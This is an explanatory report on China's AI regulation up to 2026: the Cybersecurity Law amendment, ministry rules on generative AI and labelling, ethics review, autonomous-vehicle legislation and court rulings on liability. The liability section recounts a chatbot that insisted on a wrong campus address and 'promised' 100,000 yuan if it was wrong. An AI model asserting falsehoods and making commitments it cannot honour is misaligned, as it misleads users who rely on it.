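When 2025 ended, China had detailed, binding rules for several kinds of AI service, and ministries had written nearly all of them. The legislature had added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, one day after the deadline. The table matches the main instruments to the parts of the 2025 goal. CAC is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and a "ministry notice" is a circular that ranks below a departmental rule.

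| Part of the goal | Instrument | Issuer | Rank | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | NPC Standing Committee | law | 1 November 2021 |
| Laws | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | NPC Standing Committee | law | 1 January 2026 |
| Regulations | Network data security regulations, Article 19 | State Council | administrative regulation | 1 January 2025 |
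| Regulations | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three others | departmental rule | 1 March 2022 |
| Regulations | Provisions on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media) | CAC and two others | departmental rule | 10 January 2023 |
| Regulations | Interim Measures for generative AI | CAC and six others | departmental rule | 15 August 2023 |
| Regulations | Measures on labels for AI content | CAC and three others | ministry notice | 1 September 2025 |
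| Ethical norms | Governance principles | expert committee set up by the science ministry | not binding | published June 2019 |
| Ethical norms | Ethical norms for AI | same committee | not binding | published September 2021 |
| Ethical norms | Trial measures on ethics review | science ministry and nine others | ministry notice | 1 December 2023 |
| Security assessment | Basic security requirements for generative AI | national standards authorities | recommended standard | 1 November 2025 |

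### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

The AI article was added late to a bill on other subjects. The internet regulator consulted the public on amending the Cybersecurity Law in 2022 and again in spring 2025, and the Standing Committee held the first reading in September 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025). On 23 October, Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced that the next draft would include AI. He called the new article a 原则性规定 (provision of principle), according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The second reading began on 24 October, and the Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October.

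The public sent in 162 comments after the first reading, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), but the bill did not yet include the AI article. The article probably moved so fast because the bill, unlike an AI law, already had drafters, a sponsor and a place in Category I of the five-year plan.

Under Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and on key technologies such as algorithms, and builds up training data and computing power. It also improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, and promotes the use and sound development of AI. In a second paragraph, the state encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity work. The article gives companies no duty and sets no penalty, so a regulator could not fine a developer for breaching it. Some English reports made the article sound stronger. Xinhua (2025)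 wrote that it stipulates "enhanced AI safety regulations", but the Chinese text uses 监管, which means "supervision".

The amendment did raise fines, but for breaches of other duties. According to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure now face fines of up to 10 million yuan if their neglect of network security has serious results. Network operators face the same maximum for failing to stop prohibited information in the most serious cases. This second fine could apply to an AI company, but also to the owner of an ordinary web forum.

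Article 20 may matter more to ministries than to companies, because it could give ministries the legal basis they need to impose new obligations. Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in Guangming Daily in September 2026 that the amendment confirms in statute a governance approach previously scattered across lower-ranking rules. Ministries can now cite the article, though whether such general wording can support a specific new duty is open to argument.

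Older laws do restrict some uses of AI. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and fair, and bars companies from using them to charge customers unreasonably different prices. People can also demand an explanation of an automated decision that affects them significantly, and can refuse one that a machine made alone. Article 1019 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, prohibits violating a person's image rights by using information technology to forge their image, which covers many deepfakes. These statutes impose substantive duties on the use of personal data or a person's face, but they don't govern how a company builds, tests or releases an AI system.

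### Regulations and ministry rules

The State Council's main contribution was Article 19 of the network data security regulations, which Premier Li Qiang signed in September 2024. The article requires providers of generative AI to manage their training data more securely and to guard against data security risks. This duty is enforceable, but the article does not specify the level of security required.

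The departmental rules are much more specific. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to let users switch off recommendations based on their personal traits, and to file details of algorithms that could sway public opinion. The 2023 rules on synthetic media require companies to verify users' identities and to label content that might mislead the public. Companies must also remind users to get a person's consent before editing that person's face or voice.

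The Interim Measures for generative AI impose the widest range of duties. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, keep prohibited content out of their systems' output, and retrain or otherwise correct a system that produces it. The measures exempt systems not offered to the public in China, including models that a laboratory uses only internally.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on several kinds of AI content, including chatbot text, synthetic voices and swapped faces, and to add hidden labels to the files' metadata. Platforms have to check for AI content and alert users to it. Companies that ignore the labelling rules risk fines, suspension and the loss of business permits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

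The rules' low legal rank limits the penalties ministries can impose on their own authority. The largest fine in the rules on recommendation algorithms is 100,000 yuan, a hundredth of the maximum in the amended Cybersecurity Law. The generative AI measures refer regulators to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information for heavier penalties. If a breach violates none of those laws, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

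### Ethics and security assessment

The ethical norms came early and had little force, since neither set carries penalties. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight principles, including fairness, privacy and controllability. In September 2021 it added 18 requirements that were more specific, for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI.

The 2023 trial measures set procedures for part of this. Institutions working in ethically sensitive areas of science, including AI, must set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review certain projects, such as algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. In August 2025, four months before the deadline, several ministries put separate draft ethics rules for AI out for consultation. According to IAPP, the draft covers research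 and services that could affect health, reputation, the environment or public order, and lets companies use an outside service centre instead of their own committee.

The capacity to assess and control AI security was further along, at least for chatbots and similar services. Providers of services that are open to the public and could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the CAC, which had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In the assessment, as set out in a technical document from February 2024, companies draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The document lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights.

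The authorities had a working way to check chatbots' output before the chatbots were released to the public. They had much less control over dangers that do not show up in answers to users, or over systems that are never released to the public. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance.

### Was the goal met?

If rules of any rank count, the State Council largely met the 2025 goal. It had promised only an "initial" system, and by the deadline there were binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and labels for AI-generated content, along with ethical norms and a registration scheme that regulators used. These rules covered a mass market. Xinhua reported that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier. The weak points are the ethical norms, most of which are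 voluntary, and autonomous driving and service robots, the two areas where the 2017 plan called for safety rules first.

On the strict reading, the goal required laws that impose substantive duties concerning AI, and China missed it. Article 20 creates no duties for companies. The privacy law and the Civil Code come closer, and arguably satisfy even this reading, since automated decisions are often made by AI. But the goal was to have AI laws, and the central duties on AI providers (to assess a service, register it and source its training data lawfully) all come from departmental rules, which ministries can change without a vote in the legislature.

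The best argument for the strict reading is that the State Council added the word "laws" only in the 2025 goal, and the word would be redundant if departmental rules were enough. A defender of the broad reading can answer that "laws and regulations" is a stock phrase, and that the 2025 goal still went further than the 2020 one because its scope was wider. The broad reading is probably closer to how Chinese officials understood the goal, but the strict one is more useful for judging what changed in law because it separates duties that the legislature has endorsed from those that depend on a ministry.

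The State Council does not appear to have published its own assessment of whether the 2025 goal was met, and official statements are mixed. The Party's call in October 2025 to "refine" AI laws and regulations implies that some already existed. But around the same time, according to Xinhua, Hao Ping, a member of the Standing Committee, stressed the need to establish a legislative framework so that AI technologies comply with security standards. A year later, Wang Ruomeng also spoke of the system as unfinished.

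### Autonomous driving

When the deadline passed, driverless cars in China ran under local rules, such as Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, and ministry-approved pilot schemes. The national Road Traffic Safety Law had no rules for them. A draft revision, which the State Council approved in June 2026, would add some. MLex's *China cabinet approves Road Traffic Safety Law overhaul to spur autonomous driving* (2026) reported that the draft was expected to clarify the vehicles' legal status and who is liable. The Standing Committee held the first reading on 25 August.

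According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), the draft is the first comprehensive revision of a law enacted in 2003, and government agencies had consulted the public on changes in 2015 and 2021. The 2021 version had a provision on testing automated vehicles and eventually allowing them on the roads, and the new draft has a whole chapter on them.

The chapter first distinguishes autonomous vehicles from driver assistance, a difference that advertisements often blur. An autonomous vehicle does all of the driving under the conditions its maker designed it for, while driver assistance does only part of it. A car with only driver assistance, or with its autonomous mode off, falls under the ordinary rules. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that the rules for conventional vehicles cannot apply directly to a car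 that drives itself, and that the draft would be the first Chinese law to recognise such cars as legal.

According to Beijing News, before an autonomous vehicle could go on the road, it would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner would have to register it. The maker would have to ensure that the autonomous mode cannot start outside the intended conditions. If the car broke a traffic rule in that mode, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible unless it could prove that the violation was unrelated to the autonomous function. After a crash, the police could retrieve the vehicle's data. The unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* adds that a joint risk assessment could lead to a suspension, ban or recall.

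Even this detailed chapter leaves important matters to lower-ranking rules. The public security ministry would lead the drafting of the procedure for penalising manufacturers, People's Daily reported, and the State Council would write the rules on compulsory insurance. The industry ministry has separately issued mandatory technical safety standards, effective 1 July 2027, for cars that can drive themselves under set conditions, including those that still need a person ready to take over. The standards require an autonomous system to be at least as safe as a qualified human driver, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026).

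The public could comment on the draft law until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) shows that it was not among the bills the Council of Chairpersons sent back to the Standing Committee on 4 November, and it had not become law that month. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings, which would leave plenty of time before 2030.

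Nine years after Wang Zhigang promised safety regulations for autonomous driving, the proposed revision would put the subject into a law, which ranks higher than the kind of rule he seemed to have in mind. If the revision passes, it will support the 2030 goal with a statute that sets detailed duties for companies that make an AI product, which the 2025 goal lacked. The revision covers only road traffic, so it will not help with service robots.

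### Liability for harm

The traffic bill determines who is responsible to the police for a violation. Its autonomous-vehicle chapter provides for crash investigations and insurance but, judging by the guide's summary, has no special rule for how the manufacturer, the owner and the person in the car would share the cost of compensating an injured person. Compensation would still depend on the general rules on traffic accidents, defective products and fault.

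Courts have started to work out how those general rules apply to AI. Liang recounts that in June 2025 a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the company that ran the chatbot. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, in December 2025 according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) and in January 2026 according to Liang. The court applied a fault standard and found that the company had taken reasonable care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and by warning users about errors. It also held that an AI system is not a legal subject, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company.

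That ruling bears on the 2017 plan's task of clarifying the "legal subject" of AI, but one court's decision does not bind others in China. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on AI disputes, in 24 articles. They deal with deepfakes, misuse of personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving autonomous vehicles, according to Lv's *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (2026). *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reported that the guidance on vehicles addresses cases in which a defect and a driver's mistake together cause the harm.

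The guidance makes the system more complete, so it counts towards the 2030 goal under the broad reading. But the court worked from existing laws, including the Civil Code, and could not change the basic rules of liability. No statute yet specifies whether a general-purpose AI system is a product, whose maker can be liable for a defect without being at fault, or a service, whose provider is usually liable only if at fault. No statute divides responsibility among the company that develops a model, the business that builds a service on it and the person who uses it, either.

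Copyright is also unsettled. The Supreme People's Court left open whether developers may train models on copyrighted works and whether copyright can protect AI-generated content, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).
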